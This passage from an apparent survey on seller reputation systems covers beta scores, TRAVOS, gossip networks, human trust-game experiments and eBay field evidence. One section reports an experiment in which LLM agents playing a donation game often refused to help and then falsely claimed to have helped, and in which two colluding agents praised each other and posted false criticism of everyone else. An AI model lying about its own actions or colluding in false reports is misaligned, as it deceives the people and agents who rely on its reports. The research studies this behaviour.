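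This is another form of the delay problem. If the $4 seller can cheat 15 times before a full boycott starts, its threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.955. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, one betrayal lowers the score to 0.833, every buyer leaves immediately, and the threshold returns to 0.5.

The same setting would ruin many honest sellers. Suppose one careful job in ten fails through bad luck. If old records never fade, the seller's score settles near 0.90 and the seller stays in business. With a factor of 0.9, the first failure pushes the score below the bar, and it can never recover if records fade only with new dealings. A factor of 0.98 is a compromise. The unlucky seller's score averages about 0.88, barely above the bar, and a seller with a perfect record can cheat seven times before buyers leave, which puts the threshold at about 0.91.

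Buyers may also compare sellers with one another instead of holding them to a fixed standard. If ten sellers offer the same list at the same price and every buyer picks the seller with the highest score, a seller whose score falls from 0.990 to 0.981 could lose all its sales. Even a score that changes slowly can therefore put pressure on sellers in a crowded market. The fifth section covers how much real sellers lose from bad ratings.

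### The evidence behind a score

A seller with eight good dealings out of ten gets a beta score of 0.75, and one with 80 out of 100 gets 0.79. The scores are close, but a buyer has much more reason to rely on the second. A model can measure this as the probability that the seller's true reliability lies within some margin of the score. With a margin of 0.1, the probability is about 58 per cent for the first seller and about 99 per cent for the second. For a seller whose only dealing was good, it is 27 per cent.

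Gatta and colleagues call a seller's score the level of its reputation, and the length of the record behind that score the reputation's maturity. In their model each makes the other more valuable, so a better score attracts more additional business when the record is long. eBay shows both, with the percentage of positive ratings next to the number of ratings.

When buyers demand evidence, established sellers have more to lose. At the 0.87 bar, a new seller needs six good dealings in a row before any buyer will pay $10, and until then it must sell for less. An established seller would have to go through this again under a new name, so it has more reason to protect its old one. But maturity can also protect a seller that cheats and keeps its name. In one version of Gatta and colleagues' model, a betrayal lowers the seller's level while its record keeps getting longer, so the seller keeps part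 of what it had built up.

Even a long record may mislead buyers if it comes from a different type of task. A seller that is excellent at translation may be poor at checking code. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, 2026) proposes separate records for each type of task, each marked with how strictly somebody checked the work. Separate records make forecasts better, but they could also weaken the threat of a bad score, because a seller that cheats on one type of task keeps a clean score on the others.

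### TRAVOS: own experience first, then advice

Everything so far assumes that the reports are honest. *TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) presents a model for buyers that cannot assume this. The buyer first uses its own dealings with the seller to compute the beta score and the probability that the true value lies within a chosen margin of that score. If the probability reaches the buyer's minimum, the buyer asks nobody else. Otherwise, it collects other buyers' reported counts of good and bad dealings, adjusts them and adds them to its own.

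The adjustment depends on how each adviser's earlier advice turned out. TRAVOS divides the range of scores into five equal bins. If an adviser reports 80 good dealings and 20 bad, the score is 0.79, which falls in the fourth bin, 0.6 to 0.8. The buyer looks back at every seller for which this adviser gave an opinion in that bin, and counts how often its own dealing with that seller then went well. From these counts it calculates the adviser's accuracy, which is the probability that such opinions go with success rates between 0.6 and 0.8.

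Teacy and colleagues then pull the advice towards ignorance. An accuracy of 1 leaves the report untouched. An accuracy of 0 turns it into a flat curve with an average of 0.5, which is what the buyer would believe if it knew nothing. In between, the average and the spread of the reported curve move in proportion, and the buyer converts the result back into counts. Working the formulas through for the report of 80 good and 20 bad gives these values:

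| How earlier advice in the same bin turned out | Accuracy | Good dealings the report counts as | Bad dealings the report counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier advice | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 7 of 10 dealings went well | 0.54 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| 70 of 100 dealings went well | 0.97 | about 58 | about 15 |
| 2 of 10 dealings went well | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The discount is severe, especially for large claims. A stranger's report of 100 dealings counts for less than one and a half, so a liar gains little by inventing a large number of dealings.

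Jøsang and Ismail had also discounted advisers' reports, but by the adviser's general reputation. In their scheme, a good report from an adviser with five good records and no bad ones counts as 0.63 of a report, and one from an adviser with no record counts as zero. But a trader with an excellent reputation as a seller can still give poor advice. Jøsang's later work distinguishes trusting Bob to recommend a mechanic from trusting him to mend the car. TRAVOS rates advisers only on their advice.

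Teacy and colleagues tested TRAVOS in a simulated market with 101 sellers, whose reliability ranged evenly from 0 to 1, and 20 advisers. Some advisers were accurate, some added random noise, and some lied by reporting reliable sellers as unreliable and unreliable sellers as reliable. They compared TRAVOS with a filtered beta system, which discards reports far from the average. When half or all of the advisers lied, TRAVOS's estimates were at least as good as the filtered beta system's and improved with experience, while the filtered beta system's did not. When every adviser lied, both models did worse than a buyer that guessed 0.5 for every seller. The filtered beta system had a small advantage when all the advisers were noisy and the buyer had little experience of them, probably because random errors cancel out.

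When half the advisers lied and a buyer had only ten earlier encounters with each of them, a buyer that combined their advice with its own experience was for a time less accurate than one that relied on experience alone. This problem disappeared after 20 encounters.

The tests measured how well buyers estimated sellers whose behaviour never changed, not whether sellers that could choose would behave better. The discount weakens honest warnings as well as false ones. A buyer that knows nothing of a seller gives it a score of 0.5. A stranger's report of one bad dealing would lower the score to 0.33 if the buyer believed it, but under TRAVOS the score falls only to 0.47. A seller that cheats a buyer unknown to the rest of the market therefore has little to fear from that buyer's complaint, at least until several others repeat it.

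### One public score or many private ones

A central score gives buyers the most power to act together, because one report changes the number that everyone sees. Yu and Singh object that a buyer who sees only the total cannot tell which of the ratings behind it to trust.

In Yu and Singh's model, each buyer's agent keeps the last ten results from every seller it has dealt with and uses two thresholds to sort them into good, bad and unclear. The shares of results in these three groups become, in order, its belief that the seller is trustworthy, its belief that the seller is not, and its remaining uncertainty. A seller with no history gets 0, 0 and 1. Yu and Singh prefer this to a beta score, in which a middling number can mean either mixed results or none.

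An agent with no experience of a seller asks its neighbours, which either answer or refer it to others. In the experiments, these referral chains had up to six steps. The agent then combines the testimony by multiplying the beliefs, discarding the part that conflicts and rescaling the rest. If two witnesses have beliefs of 0.8 and 0.9 in a seller and are otherwise uncertain, the combined belief is 0.98. If the second witness instead has a belief of 0.9 against the seller, the result is 0.29 in favour, 0.64 against and 0.07 uncertain.

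Yu and Singh see no reason for an agent with enough dealings of its own with a seller to change its mind because of what others report. Similarly, in TRAVOS, a confident buyer stops asking others. This protects buyers from slander, but it also lets a seller treat its regular customers well and cheat the occasional ones. If regulars who never ask around make up 60 per cent of the $4 seller's custom, at most 40 per cent can leave when it cheats an occasional customer, and its threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.71.

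TRAVOS has a worse effect when a victim warns a regular customer about a seller who goes on serving that customer well. Judging by its own records, the customer concludes that the victim's warnings are wrong and discounts them from then on. Teacy and colleagues acknowledge that their method marks down an honest adviser whom sellers treat differently from the buyer being advised.

Private scores have an advantage when buyers want different things. *Reputation based Buyer Strategies for Seller Selection in Electronic Markets* (Beldona, 2008) simulates buying agents that look for "friends", other buyers that are honest and share their opinions of sellers. The agents correct for differences in how each friend uses the rating scale. Friends' information helped most when buyers made few purchases or had many sellers to choose from. Buyers acting alone did best when they were cautious about new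 sellers. Buyers with trusted friends did best when they took chances on new sellers that offered the lowest price, and used their friends' opinions without the numerical ratings.

Two marketplaces can also turn the same public feedback into different scores. ERC-8004, a standard proposed for Ethereum in August 2025, gives software agents a public registry of feedback, but Gatta and colleagues note that it sets no rule for combining that feedback. Scores can also differ between blockchains. Among agents registered on several blockchains, *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found no significant correlation between an agent's scores on one chain and on another, so a seller with a very bad score on one may have a good score on another.

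### Scores designed to deter

Most of these models are designed to forecast accurately, and any pressure on sellers is a by-product. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead presents a score designed as a penalty. In its simulated market, 30 LLM merchants write their own product listings and can invent attractive features. The platform sees only complaints, some of which satisfied buyers file by mistake.

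Yang and colleagues change the usual score in two ways. Their rule ignores complaints up to a rate of about 7.5 per cent, roughly one and a half times the rate that an honest seller attracts, and deducts points only for the excess. It also deducts more for the same excess when a seller's score is high, up to 4.6 times as much at the top of the scale as at the bottom. They assume that buyers check trusted sellers' claims less closely, so each lie by a trusted seller produces fewer complaints. Without the larger deduction, the sellers with the most customers would be penalised least for lying. The figure of 4.6 comes from that assumption, not from market data.

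The allowance let honest sellers keep all their sales, compared with 96 per cent under a beta score or a moving average that forgets old complaints, and 91 per cent under a strong flat penalty. The new rule also served buyers and honest sellers best overall with all four LLMs tested. However, a perfectly calculating liar can invent just enough to stay within the allowance.

Publishing scores less often may also be fairer to unlucky sellers. Delay normally helps sellers who cheat, but *How often should reputation mechanisms update a trader's reputation profile?* finds that when ratings are noisy and honest sellers earn a high enough margin, publishing a summary after every k sales can produce more cooperation than publishing each rating as it arrives. One plausible reason is that good and bad luck can cancel out in a summary before buyers react, so an honest seller is less likely to lose customers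 over a single accident.

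## Gossip among agents who know each other

A buyer that posts a complaint to a shared record warns the whole market at once. Many markets have no such record, or have one that buyers do not trust, so a warning has to pass from one acquaintance to another. Some buyers never hear it and keep buying from the seller.

Suppose the $4 seller, which gains as much by cheating as it earns from an honest sale, has 100 buyers. Each buyer knows six others, and the circles of acquaintances do not overlap. The seller cheats one buyer, who tells its six acquaintances, so seven buyers know. If each of the six then tells the five others it knows, 37 know. When every buyer who knows stops buying for good, the minimum discount factor that keeps the seller honest is 0.99 if the victim tells nobody, about 0.93 after one step of gossip and 0.73 after two. A third step could reach everyone and lower the minimum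 to 0.5.

These figures overstate how well gossip works. A victim's friends often know one another, and if two of each friend's five other contacts have already heard the news, two steps reach at most 25 buyers and the threshold is 0.80. Buyers may also not pass a warning on. If each passes it on only half the time, two steps reach 11 or 12 buyers on average, and the threshold is about 0.90.

Word of mouth is also slow. Suppose the news moves one step each round, so that seven buyers have left by the next round, 37 by the one after, and everybody by the third. Once the seller has cheated, it will lose all its customers whatever it does, so it may as well keep cheating for the two rounds before the last of them leave. Those extra gains raise the threshold to about 0.75, compared with 0.5 if everyone had heard at once.

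Gossip also protects some buyers better than others. A seller that cheats a buyer with no acquaintances loses only that buyer's business, so a seller that can see who talks to whom will treat well-connected buyers well and cheat isolated ones.

### Passing on hearsay

In the example, the victim's friends hear a first-hand account, which reaches their own friends as hearsay. *Exploiting Reputation in Distributed Virtual Environments* (Quattrociocchi and Conte, 2011) simulates what buyers gain when hearsay can spread. The market has 15 buyers and 100 sellers, whose goods range in quality from 1 to 100. In each turn, a buyer asks one other buyer for information, makes one purchase and answers any questions it receives. When a seller runs out of stock, a similar seller with a new name replaces it, so buyers have to keep searching.

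In one version, buyers could report only their own image of a seller. In the other, they could also report what they had heard, without vouching for it. Buyers got goods of the same average quality in both versions, but they reached that quality faster with hearsay. "I don't know" remained a common answer when buyers could share only their own images, but it became rarer with hearsay as bad reputations spread.

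When stock is limited, buyers have a reason to keep quiet about a good seller, since telling others means sharing what it sells. They can warn others about a bad seller without this concern, because nobody wants its stock. Warnings may therefore spread more freely than recommendations, which helps buyers who want to put pressure on a cheat. However, the simulated sellers could not respond to that pressure because each had a fixed quality.

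### Weighing friends' advice against one's own records

A buyer that hears a warning about a seller may have dealt with that seller before and found nothing wrong. Some of the models in the last section let a confident buyer ignore other buyers' reports, so a seller can cheat strangers while treating its regular buyers well. In *An Investigation of Sharing of Seller Reputation Among Buyers in Agent-Based Markets*, Beldona and Tsatsoulis (2007) gave a buyer's own experience and other buyers' reports equal weight.

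The simulated buyers rate each purchase from −1 to 1 according to its quality. A buyer's own rating of a seller is the average of its last five purchases from that seller, provided it has made at least three. Before buying, it asks its friends for their ratings, averages them, and takes the midpoint between that average and its own rating. If a seller has earned 0.8 from a regular customer but −0.6 from the customer's friends, its score is 0.1, and the regular will switch to any seller that scores higher. A seller that treats its regulars well can therefore lose them by cheating their friends.

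Beldona and Tsatsoulis measured how many purchases a buyer needed before it had explored every seller and could settle on the best. With ten sellers and three purchases from each, a buyer without friends needs 30. Friends shortened the search, but having more than about three added little. In markets of four or more sellers, the biggest improvement came from having one friend instead of none.

A buyer therefore needs only a few friends to find a good seller. Deterring cheating is harder, because it depends on how many buyers hear about each act of cheating. In the market of 100, three friends each would be plenty for finding a good seller, but one step of gossip would then reach only four buyers, and the seller's threshold would be 0.96.

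The three-purchase rule also weakens the threat. A buyer that has dealt with a seller only once or twice gives it a neutral 0, and the buyer's friends leave that 0 out of their averages. The rule gives every seller several chances to prove itself, as Beldona and Tsatsoulis intended, but it also lets a seller cheat every buyer twice before any buyer warns another. This did no harm in their simulation, where each seller's quality stayed within a fixed range. They also assumed that friends never lie and that all buyers judge quality the same way.

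Counting silence as a neutral opinion, instead of leaving it out, would dilute the victim's opinion. *Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026) studies learning agents that hold opinions of one another between −1 and 1 and average them with those of every agent within a certain distance. If the victim's opinion of a cheat is −1 and six neighbours have no opinion, which counts as 0, the average is about −0.14.

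Wu and Silva varied how far gossip spreads, from zero, where agents keep their opinions to themselves, to infinity, where everyone shares with everyone. This distance affected how much agents cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma with changing partners and in a game about harvesting apples, which stop growing back where players pick them all. In the apple game, gossip raised rewards and made play more peaceful. However, an agent's reputation directly changes its reward in these games, so a bad reputation hurts the agent even if others don't act on it, whereas a seller in an open market suffers only if buyers leave.

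Another approach is to act only on the latest report. *Robust Reputation in Decentralized Markets* (Franks and Griffiths, 2015) compared four simple ways of using gossip and found that this one reduced selfish behaviour by up to 25 per cent. Gossip was especially useful to agents with little or no history of their own, such as newcomers. Acting on the latest report lets buyers respond quickly when a seller starts cheating, but a single false report can mislead them.

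### False gossip

Lies weaken the pressure that gossip puts on sellers. Suppose a share e of all reports state the opposite of what happened. A seller that cheats then gets a bad report with probability 1 − e, and an honest seller gets one with probability e, so cheating raises the chance of a bad report by 1 − 2e. If a quarter of reports are false, this increase is 0.5, half what it would be if all buyers reported honestly. If half are false, cheating doesn't change the chance of a bad report, and if more than half are false, cheating lowers it.

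*Gossip-Based Self-Organising Agent Societies and the Impact of False Gossip* (Savarimuthu, Purvis and colleagues, 2013) simulates about 100 agents that share files within groups. An agent loses 0.1 when it gives a file and gains 1 when it receives one, so everyone would rather take than give. Each agent has a fixed cooperativeness from 0 (never shares) to 10 (always shares). After asking another agent for a file, an agent tells one random member of its group whether the other agent shared.

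Before giving a file, an agent asks five other members whether the agent requesting it is the least cooperative in the group, and refuses if so. An agent that is refused too often looks for another group. The group it wants to join asks five of the agent's old companions about it, and larger groups set a higher standard. If average cooperativeness is 6, a group of 14 admits an agent with a score of about 4.4, but a group of 25 requires about 6.9. Over time, generous agents gather in some groups and free riders in others, without any central authority.

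In the simulation by Savarimuthu and colleagues, little gossip was needed for the groups to move apart in cooperativeness. The standard deviation of the groups' cooperativeness, which measured how far apart they ended up, was 2.80 when agents asked two others, 3.22 when they asked five and 3.23 when they asked fifteen.

When a quarter of the agents lied, the groups were less distinct, and when half lied, they did not separate at all. At three-quarters, they were about as distinct as at one-quarter. When everyone lied, the groups separated clearly again, because an agent with a cooperativeness of 7 had a reputation of 3 and ended up with others like itself.

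A market would not recover in this way. The file-sharing agents only had to end up among their own kind, and consistently reversed reports sort them as well as true ones. Buyers who take reversed reports literally will avoid honest sellers and buy from cheats. The file-sharing agents' cooperativeness was also fixed, so gossip could not make the free riders cooperate.

In Quattrociocchi and Conte's market, hearsay made buyers more vulnerable to lies, but it still got them better goods than first-hand reports alone until about 60 per cent of informers lied. Beyond that, false information spread faster with hearsay than without it. The buyers also learned from their own purchases, which may be why hearsay still helped when more than half of the informers lied. An earlier paper on the same kind of market, *On the effects of informational cheating on social evaluations* (Quattrociocchi, Paolucci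 and Conte, 2009), also found serious damage only when there were many liars.

In other simulations, cooperation was less robust to false gossip. Fonseca and Peters (2017), in *Will Any Gossip Do?*, cite one by Rauwolf and colleagues in which cooperation fell sharply once more than 20 per cent of messages were false, and one by Roberts in which the threshold was about 15 per cent. They then tested gossip with human participants.

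### Inaccurate gossip between people

Fonseca and Peters divided 288 volunteers into groups of twelve, half investors and half receivers. In each of 15 rounds, an investor had 10 units of laboratory money and could send any amount to a receiver. The experimenters multiplied the sum by six for some receivers and by three for others, and the receiver could return any amount. Investors correspond to buyers who pay in advance, and receivers to sellers who may cheat them. No two people were paired twice in a row, and nobody was identified by name or number, so an investor could learn about a receiver's past only from messages.

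There were four versions of the game, with 72 people in each.

- In one, investors received no messages.
- In another, the computer gave each investor a true account of the receiver's last round.
- In the gossip version, the receiver's previous investor wrote the account and was free to lie.
- The last version was the same as the gossip version, except that half the time an investor unknowingly got a message about somebody else.

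Lying was common even though nobody gained money by it. In the versions with messages, Fonseca and Peters found that 53 per cent of investors sent at least one inaccurate message, and that about 20 per cent of all messages contained an error. Investors made about three times as many errors when writing to each other as when writing to the experimenters, so carelessness explains only some of them. Of those who admitted lying, 53 per cent said they had exaggerated bad behaviour to punish it, and 16 per cent said they had misled other investors to compete with them.

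By the last five rounds, investors sent more money with either gossip or true accounts than with no messages. Receivers also returned about twice as large a share as they did without messages. The experiment found no difference between gossip and true accounts on either measure.

The kind of lie probably helps to explain this. When a receiver had returned no more than a tenth of the money, 31 per cent of messages made its behaviour sound worse than it was, compared with 10 to 15 per cent for better-behaved receivers. These exaggerations are inaccurate, but they still steer investors away from a cheat. The formula above overstates their harm because it assumes that every lie reverses the truth.

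Investors also gained by acting on gossip. Those told that the receiver had returned more than a fifth of the money earned 80 to 100 per cent more by sending 9 or 10 units than by sending nothing. Those told that it had returned less never earned more by sending money than by keeping it. A collective boycott needs uninvolved buyers to avoid a known cheat, and these payoffs gave them a selfish reason to do so.

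When half the messages were misdirected, investors trusted receivers less than with ordinary gossip, and their trust was not statistically distinguishable from that of investors with no messages. Receivers returned less than with ordinary gossip, but consistently more than without messages. Total earnings were slightly higher than without messages, but the difference could be due to chance. Compared with no gossip, partly misdirected gossip therefore improved the behavior of the "sellers" but hardly increased the "buyers'" trust in them.

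Fonseca and Peters suggest that the threat of gossip worked because receivers worried about their reputations more than investors' behaviour justified. People might not correct that mistake in 15 rounds, but a software seller that records how its sales change after each bad report could correct it quickly. Investors could also avoid a suspect receiver at no cost by keeping their money, whereas a buyer that needs an address list today may have to buy from a suspect seller.

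Fehr and Sutter's *Gossip and the Efficiency of Interactions* (2016) reports a similar result from a separate experiment. An onlooker watched each receiver and could send an unverifiable message to that receiver's next investor. The messages were sometimes wrong, but total earnings were still much higher than without gossip. Fonseca and Peters conclude from the two studies that gossip is better than no gossip even when 20 or 50 per cent of it is inaccurate, and whether or not the gossiper was a victim.

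### Public gossip between language models

The simulated agents described so far followed fixed rules or learned by trial and error. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, gave the same problem to agents run by large language models. In every game in their system, ALIGN (Agentic Linguistic Gossip Network), one agent acts and its partner sees what it did. The partner then writes a public message of up to 150 words, choosing one of five tones: praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical. Everyone can read the full message log before deciding how to treat anyone. The prompts tell each agent to care only about its own long-run payoff.

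Zhu and colleagues first analysed a donation game. In each round, a donor can pay a cost c to give its partner a larger benefit b. The two then swap roles, find new partners and never meet again, so a donor can expect a return only from others who have heard how it behaved. Suppose every donor helps partners with a clean record and refuses the rest. An agent that always helps pays c now, receives b next round, pays c in the round after, and so on. With a discount factor δ, this is worth

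−c + δb − δ²c + δ³b − … = (δb − c)/(1 − δ²)

An agent that refuses to help gets nothing from then on. Helping is therefore worthwhile if δ is at least c/b, which was 1/5 in the experiments. Nobody helps if the agents know which round is the last, or if nobody reports what donors do. Even with gossip, it remains stable for everyone to refuse, so a high enough δ makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

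In the proof, a partner neither gains nor loses by telling the truth, so in a real market a small fee for posting would be enough to keep it silent, and a small reward for lying would be enough to make it lie. The proof also has a gap. A donor that refuses to help a known cheat gets a bad report, and others then shun it, so it would do better to help the cheat. Theorists fix this by judging a refusal by the record of the agent refused, and an agent can give that reason in a message. A market with separate buyers and sellers avoids the problem, because a buyer that declines to buy has not cheated anyone.

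Zhu and colleagues ran every condition five times with nine agents, each of which acted as donor four times. They told the agents that the game would continue indefinitely and set δ at 0.99. The table shows how often donors helped when the agents ran on each of eight models. Zhu and colleagues class the first four as reasoning models, and the others are chat models.

| Model | No gossip | Messages in words | Yes/no signal, no agreed meaning | Yes/no signal, agreed meaning | Messages, and donors may describe their own acts |
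|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 20% | 99% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 3% | 56% | 22% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 19% | 36% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% | 87% | 100% | 73% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 92% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 10% | 81% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 26% | 47% | 71% |

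Natural-language messages raised cooperation with every model. The reasoning models also responded to incentives much as the theory predicts. When they knew which round was last, they helped at most 2 per cent of the time, even with gossip. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner never helped when δ was 0.1, below the threshold of 0.2, but helped 80 per cent of the time when δ was 0.5. GPT-4o mini helped every time when δ was 0.1 and 96 per cent of the time when it knew which round was last, so fear of losing donations cannot be the main reason for its generosity.

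The yes/no tests suggest that agents need to agree on what a signal means. They are weaker evidence for Zhu and colleagues' broader conclusion that simple signals cannot fully replace words. With no agreed meaning, o4-mini's cooperation dropped from 98 to 20 per cent, and one of its donors reasoned that a signal nobody could interpret would not bring it any help later. When all agents shared the understanding that 1 meant good and 0 meant bad, four models did at least as well as with words. The other four did worse, but their results varied too much between runs for five runs to be conclusive. Words probably have an advantage because models have already learned in training what praise and criticism mean.

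Letting donors describe their own behaviour resembles letting sellers reply to reviews. The strongest reasoning models stayed cooperative and nearly always told the truth. Cooperation collapsed with Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3 and Kimi-K2, whose donors often refused to help and then claimed to have helped. One Qwen3 donor expected readers to be unsure what to believe when its report contradicted its partner's. Zhu and colleagues regard ALIGN as robust to such lies because most models kept cooperating. But sellers will choose their own models, and some may choose one that lies.

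### Cheats and colluding liars

Zhu and colleagues also tested the donation game with an agent that always refused to help and never posted. The others helped it less and less as they met it and read about it. They then added two colluding agents that always refused to help, praised each other and posted false criticism of everyone else. With most of the models, the ordinary agents still earned more on average than the colluders. Capable models compared the public messages with their own experience and discounted the false criticism.

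Two liars are a mild test. Every ordinary agent could also check the false reports against those from its honest partners, and the colluders' refusals gave their victims first-hand evidence against them. The file-sharing results suggest that a larger share of liars would do more damage. The colluders also could not buy other agents' praise or threaten them with bad reviews, which the seventh section covers.

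### A market with public reviews

The final experiment is closest to the address seller's situation. Six sellers and six buyers trade, and no pair meets more than once. A customised product sells for 3 and a standard one for 1. High quality costs the seller 1 to produce and low quality costs nothing. After paying the price, the buyer gains 3 from a customised product if its quality is high and nothing if it is low. A standard product gains the buyer 2 if its quality is high and 1 if it is low.

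A seller with a customised order earns 2 from high quality and 3 from low, so it gains 1 by cheating. A buyer that distrusts the seller has no reason to refuse to trade, because buying a standard product leaves the buyer better off than not trading, even if the quality is low. The buyer's credible threat is therefore to switch to the cheaper standard product, which reduces the seller's profit from 2 to 1. By the deterrence condition, a seller stays honest if its discount factor is at least 0.5 and every later buyer would switch after it cheats. A buyer should order the customised product only if it thinks high quality is more likely than not.

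| Model | High-quality output, without / with gossip | Customised purchases, without / with gossip | Seller's average reward, without / with gossip | Buyer's average reward, without / with gossip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 11% / 99% | 8% / 95% | 1.06 / 1.91 | 1.06 / 2.93 |
| o4-mini | 82% / 83% | 27% / 72% | 0.72 / 1.61 | 2.01 / 2.49 |
| Kimi-K2 | 26% / 99% | 15% / 38% | 1.05 / 0.76 | 1.17 / 2.33 |
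| Qwen3-235B | 20% / 67% | 1% / 62% | 0.81 / 1.50 | 1.18 / 2.18 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 17% / 71% | 19% / 46% | 1.13 / 1.22 | 0.96 / 2.17 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% / 13% | 3% / 0% | 1.06 / 0.87 | 0.97 / 1.13 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% / 80% | 1% / 35% | 0.96 / 0.81 | 0.92 / 1.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0% / 35% | 19% / 20% | 1.29 / 1.04 | 0.75 / 1.42 |

With DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner, gossip had nearly the full effect the theory allows. Sellers switched to high quality, buyers trusted them enough to order the expensive product, and both sides earned more. With GPT-4o mini, which had been very generous in the donation game, high-quality output rose only from 0 to 13 per cent, and buyers stopped ordering customised products. A model's willingness to cooperate in one game is evidently a poor guide to its honesty as a seller.

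With o4-mini, sellers mostly delivered high quality even without gossip, so the threat of bad reviews could do little to improve quality. Gossip mainly reassured buyers, who ordered customised products 72 per cent of the time with it and 27 per cent without it.

Buyers gained from gossip with all eight models, but sellers lost with four of them. Kimi-K2's sellers delivered high quality 99 per cent of the time, while buyers paid for the customised product only 38 per cent of the time. A seller that delivers high quality on a standard order earns nothing, since the price only covers its cost, so sellers averaged 0.76 instead of 1.05. The drop could be due to chance, since there were only five runs. But a seller that always delivers low quality earns at least 1 on every sale, so Kimi-K2's sellers would have earned more by ignoring their reputations. Buyers can't use reputation to put pressure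 on a seller if a good reputation doesn't earn it more than a bad one.

These results depend on conditions that an open market may not provide. Every buyer writes a message after every round, at no cost. If only one sale in ten led to a message, the seller's threshold would rise from 0.5 to 0.91. Buyers also know exactly which quality the seller chose, so no honest seller gets a bad review through bad luck. Sellers also read in their prompts that the message will be permanent and may affect how others treat them.

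Every agent can read every message, so a warning reaches the whole market in one step, whereas the warning that reached 37 buyers took two. Reading the whole log would become impractical in a large market, so Zhu and colleagues suggest that an agent could look up only the messages about its current partner. That works only if the partner has kept the same name since it cheated, as every seller in the experiment did.

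With six sellers and six buyers who never meet twice, trading can last only six rounds, so a seller that behaved well was responding to a future described in its prompt rather than one it had experienced. The eight models also date from 2024 and 2025. If newer models reason better about incentives, the donation results suggest they will be more honest as sellers when reviews are reliable and they don't know when trading will end, and will cheat more consistently when they know which sale is their last.

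## What a bad reputation costs a seller, and how sellers respond

Sellers in Zhu and colleagues' market read in their prompts that a bad review might reduce their future trade, while sellers on a real site find out from their sales. The best evidence comes from eBay, where economists have measured how a bad rating affects a seller's business and how sellers respond.

### The first bad rating

Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, found that sellers' weekly sales grew by 5 per cent a week before their first negative rating and shrank by 8 per cent a week after it. Suppose a seller makes 100 sales in the week the rating arrives. At those rates, its weekly sales four weeks later will be about 72 instead of 122, and it will have lost about 126 sales in total. If it earns $4 a sale, the rating has cost it about $500. Cheating a buyer for an extra $4 would then lose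 the seller money on average, even if only one cheated buyer in a hundred complained.

The same rating costs a seller that makes one sale a week only about $5 over the month. If the damage doesn't last longer than that, cheating is profitable when fewer than about four in five cheated buyers complain.

Cabral and Hortaçsu (2006) explain the method in a working paper also called *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, and give slightly different figures, from 7 per cent growth to a 7 per cent decline. They collected the records of 819 sellers of laptops, collectable coins and Beanie Babies, and compared the four weeks before each bad rating with the four weeks after. eBay did not publish old sales, so they counted ratings instead, assuming that a steady share of buyers leave one.

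A seller losing interest in its business might ship late and list fewer goods, so its ratings and sales would fall together without one causing the other. To separate the effect of ratings from that of sellers' conduct, Cabral and Hortaçsu examined 41 first negative ratings that buyers had evidently left by mistake, since the accompanying comments were full of praise. These sellers had done nothing wrong, yet their average sales growth fell from about 14 per cent a week to minus 12 per cent. The sample is small, but it suggests that the rating itself hurts sales.

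Cabral and Hortaçsu found no clear fall in sales after a seller's second and third negatives. These later negatives also came sooner than the first. The average laptop seller made 93 sales before its first negative and 59 more before its second. Several checks went against the idea that buyers complain more readily about a seller that already has a negative. Buyers who left second negatives were no more critical of other sellers than those who left first ones. A student who compared pairs of comments without knowing their order judged the second one harsher in 51 per cent of pairs, about what chance would produce.

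Cabral and Hortaçsu conclude that sellers try less hard once they have lost a perfect record. In their model, a good seller almost never gets a negative rating, so the first one convinces buyers that the seller is bad, and the seller then gains little from careful work. The threat of a bad rating therefore motivates a seller most before it has received one. To keep pressure on a seller after its first offence, a market has to leave it something to lose or a way to rebuild its reputation.

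In the eBay auctions that Cabral and Hortaçsu studied, a seller's percentage of negative ratings had no clear effect on price until eBay began to display it in March 2003. Before then, eBay showed a running total of ratings beside the seller's name, and a buyer who wanted the percentage of negatives had to open another page and work it out. After the change, each extra percentage point of negatives went with a price that Cabral and Hortaçsu put at 15 per cent lower, though their coefficients, added together, imply about 10 per cent.

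### What an established name is worth

Sellers with good records may also write better descriptions and answer questions faster, so comparing their prices with other sellers' can overstate the value of the record. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) avoided this problem by having one dealer sell under several names. The dealer, co-author John Swanson, traded in vintage postcards and had a score above 2,000 with a single negative rating. He put together 200 pairs of similar lots, such as two batches of Valentine cards, and randomly chose one lot from each pair to sell under his own name. He sold the other under one of seven new names with no ratings, in a different week, with the same starting price and service.

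Swanson sold 63 per cent of the lots listed under his own name and 56 per cent of those listed under new names. Resnick and colleagues estimate that buyers would pay 8.1 per cent more when the seller used the established name, with a range of uncertainty from just below zero to about 18 per cent. Old customers may account for some of the premium. People who had rated Swanson before the experiment made up 17 per cent of the bidders on lots under his own name, compared with 11 per cent on lots under the new names.

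Losing a premium of 8.1 per cent is a modest penalty for cheating. If the $4 seller charges $10 under its good name, then even if cheating once reduced it to the standing of a newcomer, it could still charge about $9.25 and earn $3.25 a sale instead of $4. By the deterrence condition, it stays honest only if its discount factor is at least 0.84, compared with 0.5 when every buyer leaves.

Resnick and colleagues then bought goods from three of the new names and gave each one or two negative ratings, complaining that the goods did not match the description. In 35 further pairs, 14 lots sold under the names with negatives and 16 under the names without. Prices did not differ measurably either. The experimenters suspect that buyers looked only at the running total, which one negative barely changes, and never opened the page with the details.

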